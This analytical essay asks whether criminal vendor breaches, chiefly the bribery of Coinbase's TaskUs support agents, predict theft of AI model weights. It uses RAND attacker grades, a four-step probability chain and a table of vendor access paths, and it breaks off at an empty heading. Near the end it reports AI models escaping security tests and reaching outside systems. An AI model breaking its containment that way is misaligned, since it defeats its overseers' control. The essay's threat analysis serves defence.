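# Whether financially motivated vendor breaches predict risks to AI model weights

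## Customer data, model weights and what it means to predict

Companies hire vendors to answer customers, store files and count users, and each vendor needs some data, a password or access to a system to do its job. Criminals who want a company's data therefore often go through a vendor. Developers of artificial intelligence use vendors too, and a thief might want their model weights more than their customer records. People disagree about how much they can learn about the risk to weights from criminal thefts of customer data, and the answer depends heavily on what they expect the past thefts to predict.

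### What weights are and why possession matters

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A language model uses them in a very long series of calculations laid out by its fixed structure, or architecture. The weights start out more or less random, and the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data well enough. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organisation, treats the weights as the combined product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

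A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief still needs hardware to run the model, at a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments such models read and write). The thief also needs the architecture, which is hard to keep secret and which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

Possession matters because it removes the developer's control over how a model is used. Most customers of a closed model only send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, so the developer can log their requests, block some of them, close an account or withdraw the model. None of these controls apply to someone who runs a copy on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall that copy. In 2024, RAND reported at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly,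 citing models from Meta and Mistral.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts model weights, which are a discrete digital object, with a developer's research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. That helps the defender, because a developer can keep the weights on a few secured servers and control who has access. Weights are also large (RAND assumed terabytes for a frontier model), whereas customer records are small and a support agent has to see them to do the job.

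### Vendors and attackers

A vendor here is any outside firm or contractor to which a company gives data, credentials or system access. A vendor breach can happen in two ways: an outsider gets into the vendor's systems, or someone who works for the vendor takes information their job already lets them see, for their own purposes or for a bribe. Protos' *Coinbase and Bithumb users hit by data leaks* describes a breach of the first kind at Amplitude, an analytics firm that held contact data on users of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Coinbase said it had no evidence of anyone entering its own systems.

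The attackers also differ. A financially motivated attacker breaks in to make money through extortion, fraud or resale. A state service is an intelligence or military body, or a group working for one, that breaks in for a government's purposes. These categories can overlap because a government's purposes can include making money. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) lists the North Korean military among those who regularly steal cryptocurrency.

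### The bribery of Coinbase's support agents

The Coinbase theft that became public in May 2025 is a good example of theft by criminals through a vendor, partly because the company had to report it in some detail. Coinbase is the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States. Since 2017 it had used customer service staff from TaskUs, an outsourcing firm based in Texas, some of them in Indore, India. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs workers in India earned between $500 and $700 a month.

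On 11 May 2025, Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have customer data and internal documents and demanded money to keep them private. Four days later, Coinbase (2025) said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the sender appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect information from systems they used for work. Coinbase had caught such people through its own monitoring in the previous months and dismissed them. It concluded that the cases were part of one campaign only after receiving the email.

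The Coinbase breach affected 69,461 people, according to the entry its lawyers submitted for the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025). Coinbase told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that the ransom demand was $20 million. The May 2025 filing gave a preliminary cost of $180 million to $400 million for repairing the damage and reimbursing customers. A few months later, Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported $307 million in expenses from the theft for that quarter alone. The company did not pay the ransom. In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), it offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the attackers. At the end of that year, its chief executive announced the arrest in India of a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

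The thieves obtained names, addresses, phone numbers, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, partly masked bank details, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories. They did not get passwords or private keys, and the bribed agents could not move customers' funds. But the data identified people with cryptocurrency, showed how much each of them had, and gave a caller enough detail to pass as Coinbase staff. The caller would then persuade the customer to transfer the money. CoinGape's *US DOJ Charges 21-Year-Old Over Alleged $6M+ Crypto Theft* (2026) reports US prosecutors' description of the usual script in a later case: messages warn of a problem with the account, a supposed support representative follows up, and the victim moves the funds to a "secure" wallet that belongs to the fraudsters. The prosecutors allege that the scheme targeted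 more than 50 customers and took about $6 million. CoinGape mentions no link to the 2025 theft, but the sums help explain why a customer list is worth buying.

Fraudsters could use the data against the customers, and Coinbase itself might have paid to keep the theft quiet. A person claiming to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his team bribed the agents and gathered the data, that other groups made the impersonation calls, and that they all agreed to split the proceeds. Nobody has confirmed his identity, though two security researchers who had been in touch with him found him credible. He attributed the whole operation to "the Comm", a loose network of English-speaking teenagers and people in their twenties who, by several accounts, want attention and a high score as well as money.

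*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that customers who sued TaskUs allege in their complaint that agents received $200 for each picture of a customer's account, that one agent took up to 200 pictures on some days, and that her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. If the wage figures and the alleged payment are right, an agent earned well over a week's wages from one picture. The customers also date the first thefts to September 2024, whereas Coinbase's entry in Maine gives 26 December. TaskUs calls the allegations entirely without merit and says it found only two employees who stole data, although it laid off 226 people in Indore in January 2025. The extent of the scheme inside TaskUs is therefore uncertain. There is little doubt about the method, because Coinbase and TaskUs both describe outsiders recruiting support staff.

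### RAND's grades of attacker and protection

Comparing a bribe in Indore with an intelligence agency's operation requires a common measure. RAND has the most developed one for model weights. It sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them. Each grade is matched with the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system would need to withstand those attacks.

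| Grade | Attacks (OC) | Protection (SL), with typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who fire untargeted attacks at anyone | Likely stops amateurs: ordinary commercial security products, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Likely stops most of these: weights only on servers, logs of sensitive access, reviews of suppliers' security |
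| 3 | Crime syndicates, insiders, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists | Likely stops these: access to weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, supplier security to match the developer's own |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Likely stops most of these: isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
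| 5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Might plausibly stop most of these: storage with no outside connection except for production use, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still used the same two scales in 2026.

The grades describe operations, so a strong group's half-hearted attempt gets a lower grade than its full effort. They measure capacity, not motive. RAND puts world-renowned criminal groups in OC3, the middle of the scale, with disgruntled employees who may not want money at all. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, gives a fair but rough description of the range, from opportunistic, financially driven criminals to well-resourced state operations.

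By Coinbase's account, the thieves did not have to defeat any software, and the attack required only modest technical skill. But a bribed agent is an insider, and RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 should withstand, calling them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could follow industry best practice throughout, reach SL2, and still have no good defense against someone offering its contractors $200 a picture.

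### Four steps from a vendor to the weights

Theft of weights through a vendor takes four things in sequence. Somebody has to try. The attempt has to produce a foothold at a vendor, meaning a first working access from which the attacker can look for more. There has to be a path from that foothold to the weights. Finally the attacker has to get a usable copy out. For one attacker over a given period, say a year, the probability of the whole is a product:

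P(theft through a vendor) = P(attempt) × P(foothold at a vendor, given an attempt) × P(path to the weights, given a foothold) × P(usable copy removed, given a path)

Each "given" assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. This is the chain rule of probability and contains no theory about AI. It is useful because it requires an analyst to state which step a piece of evidence bears on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a criminal group is 90 per cent likely to try, has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a foothold if it does, a 2 per cent chance of finding a path from there to the weights, and a 20 per cent chance of then getting a usable copy out. The probability of all four is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0018, or 0.18 per cent. If a run of vendor breaches convinced everybody that a group that tries is certain to gain a foothold, the result would double to 0.36 per cent, and further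 evidence about footholds could not raise it. If somebody instead discovered that the chance of finding a path was 20 per cent and not 2, the result would rise tenfold to 1.8 per cent. With these figures, news about footholds changes the estimate rather little, and most of the room for error is in the last two steps. Other figures would give a different picture, and much of the disagreement is about what the real ones are.

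In the Coinbase case the last two steps hardly existed. The agents' ordinary work screens showed the customer data, so a foothold already provided a path to it. A phone camera was enough to take a copy, which would be impossible with terabytes of model weights. The theft was also profitable at any size, since a fraudster can use 10,000 customer records without the other 59,000, whereas a tenth of a model's weights is not a working model. A success rate for thefts like this one therefore measures roughly the first two factors, and applying it to weights as if it measured all four would be a mistake.

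The formula covers only one attacker and one route to the weights. Many attackers may try, and if fifty groups with the odds above acted independently, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Their chances would probably not be independent, since all of them could use the same badly secured vendor with a path to the weights. As for routes, RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights in nine categories, only one of which is supply-chain attacks, so a developer with excellent vendors could still lose its weights through an employee or a direct break-in.

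### Three things a past breach might predict

People who cite a vendor breach as a warning about model weights may be predicting how attackers will get in, how often thefts will happen, or what kind of attacker and harm to expect. A breach record can be a good guide to one of these and a poor guide to the others, and arguments go wrong when people treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The Coinbase case is most informative about how attackers gain access. It shows that outsiders can recruit a vendor's staff for modest sums, and that a client may mistake a campaign for a few isolated cases of misconduct. The problem does not seem limited to one firm. TaskUs said that the same campaign had affected other providers working for Coinbase, and TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised* reports a later case in which a single contractor improperly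 accessed the data of about 30 customers. RAND lists both bribery and vendors with access to information among the ways of attacking weights. An AI developer with outsourced staff has good reason to expect attempts to recruit them, whatever they can reach. Break-ins at AI developers' own suppliers offer more direct evidence of what such staff can reach.

How often thieves will take weights is harder to estimate from the same record. The estimate requires a rate for the complete chain of steps, and thefts of customer data supply a rate only for a much shorter chain. Also, thousands of companies hold customer records that a fraudster can use, while only a few developers hold the weights of a frontier model. Even a perfect count of customer-data thefts would leave the rate of weight theft very uncertain. It could be far lower because the last steps are hard, or higher for some developers because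 the weights attract more determined attackers.

The Coinbase thieves wanted something they could sell quickly or use in a fraud, and customer data suited them. A state service that wanted weights for its own use would need neither a buyer nor a ransom, so the lack of a market would not deter it. The four-step product ends when the copy leaves, so it does not include the harm that follows. Coinbase could estimate its loss within a few days, reimburse customers and warn the rest to distrust callers. A developer that lost its weights would have no comparable list of victims to compensate, and the consequences would depend on who held the copy and what the model could do.

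## Three answers and the arguments for them

Security specialists write a lot about criminals who break in through vendors, and a fair amount about states that might steal model weights. Few ask what the criminal break-ins imply about the risk to weights, but specialists' remarks fit three answers, which differ in how much of the evidence from customer data thefts transfers to weights.

Strong transfer is the view that a route that worked for criminals is also open to more capable attackers, so a vendor breach is a direct warning about weights. Little transfer is the view that the targets, thieves and methods differ too much for the theft of a customer list to be useful evidence about weights. Partial transfer is the view that vendor breaches show how easily attackers gain a foothold but barely reduce uncertainty about the other steps of the four-step chain. Some people hold the strong transfer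 view more or less openly. The cases for little and partial transfer have to be assembled from several works that were written for other purposes and do not necessarily reach those conclusions.

### Strong transfer

CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers in India got into some OpenAI users' accounts through a supplier's software in late July 2026. The researchers worked for Hacktron, a small security company. OpenAI's community forum runs on Discourse, a third-party service, and people can sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find flaws in the Discourse code, but the model could not help them exploit those flaws. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that same night. By the next day, the researchers could enter the ChatGPT accounts of a subset of forum users, as well as their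 accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of those users were OpenAI employees who had connected their accounts to other applications, including internal email.

Hacktron's work took less than three days. It reported the flaw under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, and OpenAI narrowed the permissions of the forum's sign-in tokens. In a passage about the theft of weights, CBS News reasons that if such a small company could break into OpenAI that quickly, an enemy state could probably do it too, perhaps faster. This is an argument for strong transfer, although the intruders were researchers seeking a reward, not criminals.

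The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US body of officials and industry leaders, reasoned in the same way about companies in general. It reviewed Lapsus$, a loose group that included juveniles and broke into a series of well-defended companies in 2021 and 2022. The Board asked how companies could expect their expensive security programmes to stop organised criminals and states if such a group could get past them. Joyce (2023), a Board member, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* that the group's techniques were surprisingly cheap and well known. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Board also described how Lapsus$ picked out downstream vendors and telephone companies that gave it access to its intended victims.

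Onward access can extend past a vendor's clients to those clients' own customers. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a firm that manages logins for other companies. Lapsus$ got into Okta through one of Okta's own vendors, and from Okta it could reach 366 companies. Those companies could not have learned that they were exposed from a list of the first vendor's clients.

Nobody in these sources sets the argument out in full for weights. It seems to need three premises:

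1. A state service can do whatever the weaker attackers did.
2. It wants the weights and is willing to go through a vendor to get them.
3. The route that the weaker attackers opened ends at the weights, or the service can extend it that far.

If all three are true, a state service can take the weights through a vendor and has a reason to do so.

### What the stronger-attacker argument proves

The premise about ability is close to true by definition in RAND's scheme, because each grade of attacker has all the capacities of the grades below. The sizes of the operations also make it plausible. In the definitions reproduced by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an OC3 operation by a crime syndicate is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. A standard operation by a leading state institution (OC4) is comparable to a hundred people with a year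 and up to $10 million, and a top-priority one (OC5) to a thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion. An OC5 operation could probably afford any bribe that an OC3 operation could.

This premise has a small gap, though, because OC3 also includes insiders, whose advantage is the access they already have. A state service does not automatically have the login that a support agent sold to somebody else last month. It would have to find its own seller, and by then the vendor might have tightened its controls.

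At least one state-linked group has been willing to use a supplier's credentials against an important target. RAND describes how a group based in China breached the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. The breach affected tens of millions of security-clearance forms. This case does not show that states would choose the same method to steal model weights when they have other ways to get them.

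The premise about the route is by far the weakest. Hacktron could have read employees' email, but CBS News does not report that it got near the weights. An earlier break-in at OpenAI raised similar worries on similar evidence. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that someone entered an online forum where staff discussed the company's technology and took details of its design, which raised concern about state hackers. As far as anyone knew, the intruder did not get training data or algorithms. Both episodes are good evidence that outsiders can get into systems used by a leading AI developer's staff. In neither did the known route reach the weights, and greater skill does not help an attacker who has reached a system with no connection to them.

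Suppose now that the premise about ability is correct, and that criminals who try to gain a foothold at AI developers' vendors succeed half the time. A state service that tried would then succeed at least half the time. This is a real result, but it is a lower bound on one factor out of four:

P(theft by the state service through a vendor) ≥ P(it tries) × 0.5 × P(path, given a foothold) × P(usable copy removed, given a path)

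The other three factors are still unknown, so the right-hand side could be anything from 0 to 0.5. After a vendor breach, it is probably right to conclude that a state could have done the same, but concluding that a state will probably steal the weights means assuming values for those three factors without evidence.

A single breach supports even less than the formula suggests, because nobody counts the failed attempts and one success shows only that the chance was above zero. The bound also applies to a particular moment, since OpenAI changed the permissions Hacktron had used and a state service could not simply repeat the hack a month later. But the bound may be rising overall. One of the three researchers, Mohan Pedhapati, told CBS News that the hack would have taken him two to three months without Claude, and that with the models released since then it might take less than a day.

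The value of strong transfer depends on how far along the chain criminals got. The argument would be much stronger if a criminal group had taken a complete and usable set of weights through a vendor. The lower bound would then cover foothold, path and removal together, and the only remaining question would be whether a state would try.

Even if criminals have failed to take weights, states might succeed. States are at least as able as criminals, but that sets only a minimum for their chance of success. If the criminals' chance is 1 per cent, a state's could be 1 per cent or 90 per cent. RAND's experts gave a reason to expect a difference when they judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which means a developer could block every criminal and still be open to those eight.

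If criminals have failed to steal weights, it may also be because they never tried, or because they were satisfied with customer records. States may have succeeded without the public knowing. According to RAND, most state-linked and similarly persistent groups stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Repeated failure by well-funded criminals who were clearly trying to steal the weights would be mildly reassuring, because it would suggest that the easy routes are closed to everyone, but it would show little more than that.

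### Little transfer

The "little transfer" answer, that vendor breaches predict little about risks to model weights, has no obvious proponent. The case for it combines advice on storing weights, reports of what criminals sell, and lists of what states can do that criminals cannot. None of these sources concludes that vendor breaches are uninformative.

Companies hire most vendors to handle customer records, invoices or software. Hardly any of that work requires a copy of the weights, though hosting and running models does. A developer can also keep the weights away from most of its own employees. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access is cut to roughly the low tens, although others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If a developer did limit access this much, no outsourced support agent would have it, and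 bribing the entire support department would not show criminals how to reach the weights.

Another argument is that criminals can profit from an AI model without stealing its weights. The Coinbase thieves took data that fraudsters could use at once, and stolen access to AI models also sells well. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that one attacker supplied a resale service with stolen keys and ran up nearly $1 million in charges for the victim in under eight hours. Weights are harder to carry off, and a buyer would need some reason to trust the seller. If criminals do not try to steal weights, their past breaches provide no evidence about how such attempts would turn out.

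There is some evidence on the other side. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* reports an unverified claim by a group called TeamPCP to be selling about 5 gigabytes of internal code from the French AI developer Mistral. That is 0.5 per cent of the size of a one-terabyte model, which fits the idea that thieves take data that is easy to move. But the offer suggests that TeamPCP expected somebody to pay for an AI developer's secrets, and if there are buyers for code, there may be buyers for weights.

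Finally, states have methods with no criminal counterpart, and some of these go through vendors. RAND notes that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to read the classified messages of dozens of countries over several decades. A count of bribed support agents would not predict an operation in which the attacker owns the vendor. An intelligence service can also train someone to apply for a research job at the developer, which involves no vendor.

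Many specialists regard states as the main danger. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the most important priority. The paper describes the threat from states as more than any one company can handle. Several of its contributors work for Irregular, and the paper discloses that the firm could profit from the recommendations. The ranking also doesn't measure how likely any threat is. Still, if the main danger is an operation that criminals could not carry out, statistics about criminals won't measure it.

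This case is weakest in its claim that vendors seldom hold weights, because some do, and criminals have breached one of them. Fireworks AI is an inference provider, a firm that runs AI models for other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first of two breaches on a well-known, financially motivated group. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that the intruders in that breach reached partially created models. An unfinished model is very different from the finished weights of a frontier system, but the breach makes it difficult to maintain that criminals never reach weights through a vendor.

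A state with better tools can still use a simple one, as the subcontractor's credential in the Office of Personnel Management case shows. The little-transfer answer is also a claim about evidence, though people can easily mistake it for a claim about safety. Someone could hold that vendor breaches provide no evidence about risks to weights and still believe, for other reasons, that a state will steal a frontier model next year.

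### Partial transfer

Partial transfer is the view that the breaches show how attackers get in, but that claims about everything after that need separate evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Lapsus$ supports this view about as well as it supports strong transfer. Lapsus$ did not always succeed, and according to Duo, a company that sells login security, the Board found that organisations with mature, layered defences held up best. The Board also recommended that companies extend their security programmes to vendors that host critical data or have direct access to their networks. Both points rest on the assumption that attackers will get in somewhere and that the damage depends on what lies beyond the point of entry.

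RAND's method contains a similar division. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that an attack vector is a single technique and that a real campaign usually links several. When RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each vector, they counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. Code running on an employee's device with no useful permissions did not count. A high score for vendors with access to information would therefore mean that attacking through them is a good way to get closer to the weights. Reading that score as the chance of losing the weights would overestimate the risk, possibly by a great deal.

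There is good reason to expect the foothold step in particular to carry over, because the conditions that allow it don't depend on what the client makes. The people who answer a cryptocurrency exchange's customers and those who answer an AI developer's customers may work for the same outsourcing company, on similar pay, with similar logins. Their clients may also be equally inattentive to the risk from outsourcers, which the Board found many organisations leave out of their risk management programmes altogether, according to MeriTalk. The other three steps do depend on what the client makes, and a theft of customer data like the one at Coinbase doesn't show whether any of them would work for weights.

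A vendor breach can affect more than the estimated foothold rate. A developer that never checked what its outsourcers could open may also have been careless with internal permissions, in which case a breach at the outsourcer is some evidence about the path to the weights. A well-publicised breach could raise the number of attempts by encouraging imitators. RAND's scores may not give the right foothold rate for a frontier developer, because they assume an average technology company with SL1 protection, and a frontier developer may be stricter with its vendors or have more of them to watch. Partial transfer is best understood as the claim that a vendor breach should change the estimate for a foothold a lot and the estimates for the path and the number of attempts a little, unless the investigation turns up something specific about them.

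### One bought login and three forecasts

In an invented example, an AI developer hires an outside firm to handle customer support. One of the firm's agents sells her login to a criminal group for $2,000. The login gives access to a ticket system with the names, addresses and complaints of 40,000 customers, and the group copies them all. The ticket system also links to a chat channel where the developer's engineers help with difficult cases, but the group does not use the channel. The developer discovers the theft after three weeks, and its directors want to know whether they should be more worried about the security of its model weights.

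Before the theft, they had roughly estimated the chances for one state service over the coming year: 50 per cent that it would try through a vendor, 40 per cent that it would gain a foothold if it tried, 5 per cent that it would find a path from there, and 20 per cent that it would get a usable copy out along that path. They ask three advisers to revise these estimates. The figures are invented and are meant only to show where the advisers disagree.

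| | Before the theft | Little transfer | Partial transfer | Strong transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries through a vendor | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gains a foothold | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Finds a path to the weights | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Removes a usable copy | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |

The adviser who thinks the breach is weak evidence about the risk to the weights leaves her assessment of that risk unchanged. She thinks the criminals bought a login because customer records sell, and that a state intelligence service would choose a different vendor and method. She expects more thefts of customer records, and advises the directors to treat this one as a privacy problem and spend the security budget on the servers that hold the weights.

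The adviser who believes in partial transfer doubles his estimate of the chance of a foothold, because the theft shows that $2,000 is enough to buy one. He leaves his estimate for the path unchanged, since nobody yet knows where the chat channel leads, and he recommends finding out. The adviser who believes in strong transfer also doubles her estimate for the foothold, but she considers how a patient intelligence officer would use the channel, such as by posing as a support agent and sending an engineer a harmful file. She raises her estimate for the path to 25 per cent and wants the channel shut down that afternoon. Her final figure is ten times that of the adviser who changed nothing, mostly because of her guess about the channel.

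The developer can check the guess by reviewing permissions, which would take an afternoon and do more to settle the argument than another ten news reports about bribed support agents. Suppose it finds that none of the engineers in the channel can reach the weights, and that their accounts give an attacker no useful route to them. The path estimate under strong transfer should go back to about 5 per cent, and the total to 0.4 per cent, the same as under partial transfer. Suppose instead that one engineer's account can copy the weights from storage, and everyone agrees on a path estimate of 50 per cent. Strong transfer and partial transfer then both give 4 per cent. Even little transfer gives 2 per cent, because the new estimate comes from inspecting the developer's own systems and no longer depends on a comparison with customer data.

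If the buyer turned out to work for the state service, any of the totals in this example could at most double, because the chance of an attempt is already 50 per cent. If that chance had started at 2 per cent, the same discovery could multiply the totals by up to fifty. In either example, the case would no longer be evidence about financially motivated attackers.

### The facts in dispute

Knowing a few facts would resolve most of the disagreement. The most important is how often a vendor's access, alone or combined with other vendors' access as in the Okta case, leads to somewhere an attacker can copy weights. If this is common, strong transfer is roughly right whatever the thieves' motive. If it happens only at a handful of hosting firms, little transfer is a sensible rule for all other vendors.

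The answer also depends on whether state services use low-effort vendor routes when they have more demanding ones available, and whether criminals could use or sell stolen weights. If states avoid such routes and criminals can neither use nor sell the weights, few people are trying to steal them through vendors, and how easily an attacker could get a foothold hardly matters.

Removal is harder to judge from outside. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over limits on the rate at which data can leave systems with access to weights. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Every estimate also depends on how many attempts fail and how many successes go undiscovered, and a list of known breaches leaves out both.

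## Whether a vendor's access leads to the weights

A vendor can usually access little beyond what its work requires. A support firm has to see customers' accounts, and a cloud host has to run the machines that store the model. An attacker who compromises the support firm would still need much more access to reach the weights, while one inside the cloud host may already have reached them. An AI developer has many vendors between these extremes, so a single estimate of the chance that an attacker could get from a vendor to the weights would obscure large differences among vendors.

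The table lists the estimated number of further steps an attacker would need to read the weights after taking over a vendor's ordinary access. Each step means getting past one more barrier, such as an employee's account. The counts exclude getting a copy of the weights out. They are rough guesses based on the kind of work each vendor does, and a careless developer could have fewer barriers.

| Vendor | What it normally holds | Further steps to the weights |
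|---|---|---|
| Support and staffing firms | Names, contact and billing details, customers' messages | Three or more: reach one of the developer's employees, take over an account, get from there to the systems that store weights |
| Data-labelling firms | Personal data on their workers, training material, sometimes access to models | Three or more, by much the same route |
| Business software suppliers | Messages, documents, code, and any passwords that staff left in them | Two or three: find a working password, use it to enter the right systems, get past any approval |
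| Open-source components | Nothing of their own, but they run inside the developer's machines | None on a server that loads the weights, two or three on a laptop |
| Outside testers | Access to models, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Two or three if the developer runs the model, none if it hands over a copy |
| Inference providers | Prompts, customers' data and keys, the weights of the models they run | None for those models, three or more for models they do not run |
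| Cloud hosts | The machines and storage that hold the weights | None or one, depending on whether the host can read what it stores |

### From the support desk to the server

Support records can contain customers' credentials. An attacker who got into the business software of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found credentials that users had sent to its support staff, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). But such credentials give access to the customers' systems. To get the developer's weights, an attacker still has to fool or bribe an employee of the developer, and probably more than one, since few employees can access the weights.

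Data-labelling firms hire people to write and grade the examples that models learn from, and some contractors' staff can also use models that are not open to the public. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes how a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors gained access to a restricted model and let colleagues use it. This was a serious failure of access control, but using a model this way does not give anyone a copy of its weights.

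Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list suppliers that could expose a developer's research, including the makers of collaboration tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, and of security tools that can read the developer's code. Few of these suppliers need a copy of the weights, but they hold a lot of text, which can include passwords that people have pasted in. A security tool may be closer to the weights than a chat service because it often runs with high permissions on the servers it protects.

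The Cursor case shows how such leftovers can give an intruder further access. Cursor had given its inference provider, Fireworks AI, a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. Somebody obtained the key from Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions, some of which contained credentials. Those credentials gave access to several of Cursor's business tools, including an archive of old code. Cursor said that the intruder did not affect its production environment. Someone reviewing only permissions, as in the invented example of the bought login, would have found a read-only key to one storage area and probably judged it harmless. The review also has to cover what the files contain.

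A developer that uses open-source components brings outsiders' code into its own systems. CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026) reports that criminals who had tampered with TanStack, a set of free programming libraries, reached two OpenAI employees' systems. The employees had access to a limited set of internal code repositories, and the attackers took credentials for some others. TanStack helps programmers build user interfaces, so developers have little reason to install it on a server that runs a model. They do have reason to install PyTorch there, because they use it to train and run models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that in December 2022 hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch with a malicious one and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Malicious code on a server that runs a model might reach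 the weights without any further step. The experts they consulted rated attacks through software components as highly feasible for every grade of attacker.

Inference providers need a model's weights to run it. According to a funding announcement from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, companies use Fireworks to train, customise and serve open models, and Fireworks offers more than 200 of them. Greig reports that Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* adds that Cursor also used it for training. Anyone can download the original open-weight models, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them from a provider. The customised versions are private, and an attacker who controls the provider's systems may be able to read them directly. But a provider of open models has no more access than a chat service to the weights of a closed frontier model that it does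 not run.

These firms also hold credentials that could help an attacker go further. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that hosting platforms that criminals attacked in October 2026 kept customers' passwords and keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Prompts can leak too. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the security firm Dragos planted unique links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November and caught people using them. A stolen key to a model normally lets the thief use the model but not copy it. A password to the developer's own storage would be far more dangerous, and an engineer in a hurry could put one in a prompt.

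How much a vendor breach should change an estimate of the risk to model weights depends on whether that vendor's access leads to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 vendors. Two of them host its weights, and an attacker inside either has a 60 per cent chance of finding a path to the weights. At each of the other 98, the chance is 1 per cent. An attacker inside a vendor picked at random would have about a 2.2 per cent chance of finding a path, and the two hosts would contribute more than half of it. If the hosts were ten times as hard to break into as the rest, they would still account for about 11 per cent of the successful paths. News that criminals bribed a support agent concerns the other 98 vendors, so a single report of a breach at a host could justify a bigger revision than dozens of such stories.

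### One testing firm and three developers

Counting each developer's vendors separately can also mislead, because developers share them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) relays a CNBC report about models that got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly all used the security firm Irregular, which builds exercises that give a model targets, tools and freedom to act. Configuration weaknesses reportedly let the models reach external systems. Meta said an error by the testing firm gave its model internet access.

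Irregular's part in the OpenAI case is less clear. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI as describing an internal test, from which the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted itself.

In these incidents, models broke out of tests. Neither account describes an attacker getting in through the tester or anyone copying the weights, so the incidents are weak evidence about theft. They do show that a tester can control the boundary around a very capable model. In the OpenAI case, the models also had reduced safeguards, so a thief who took over a similar test could use a less restricted model without having its weights. A tester may also know its clients' weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular does security assessments and audits for frontier developers, and an intruder who found the results could use them to plan an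 attack on those developers.

Sharing a vendor doesn't necessarily raise each developer's risk, but it makes it more likely that several developers are affected at once. Suppose any testing firm has a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year. If three developers use separate firms, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 14 per cent, and the chance that all three are is 0.0125 per cent. If they share one firm, both chances are 5 per cent, so it is less likely that any of them is affected but 400 times more likely that all three are.

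### Customer records and weights as targets

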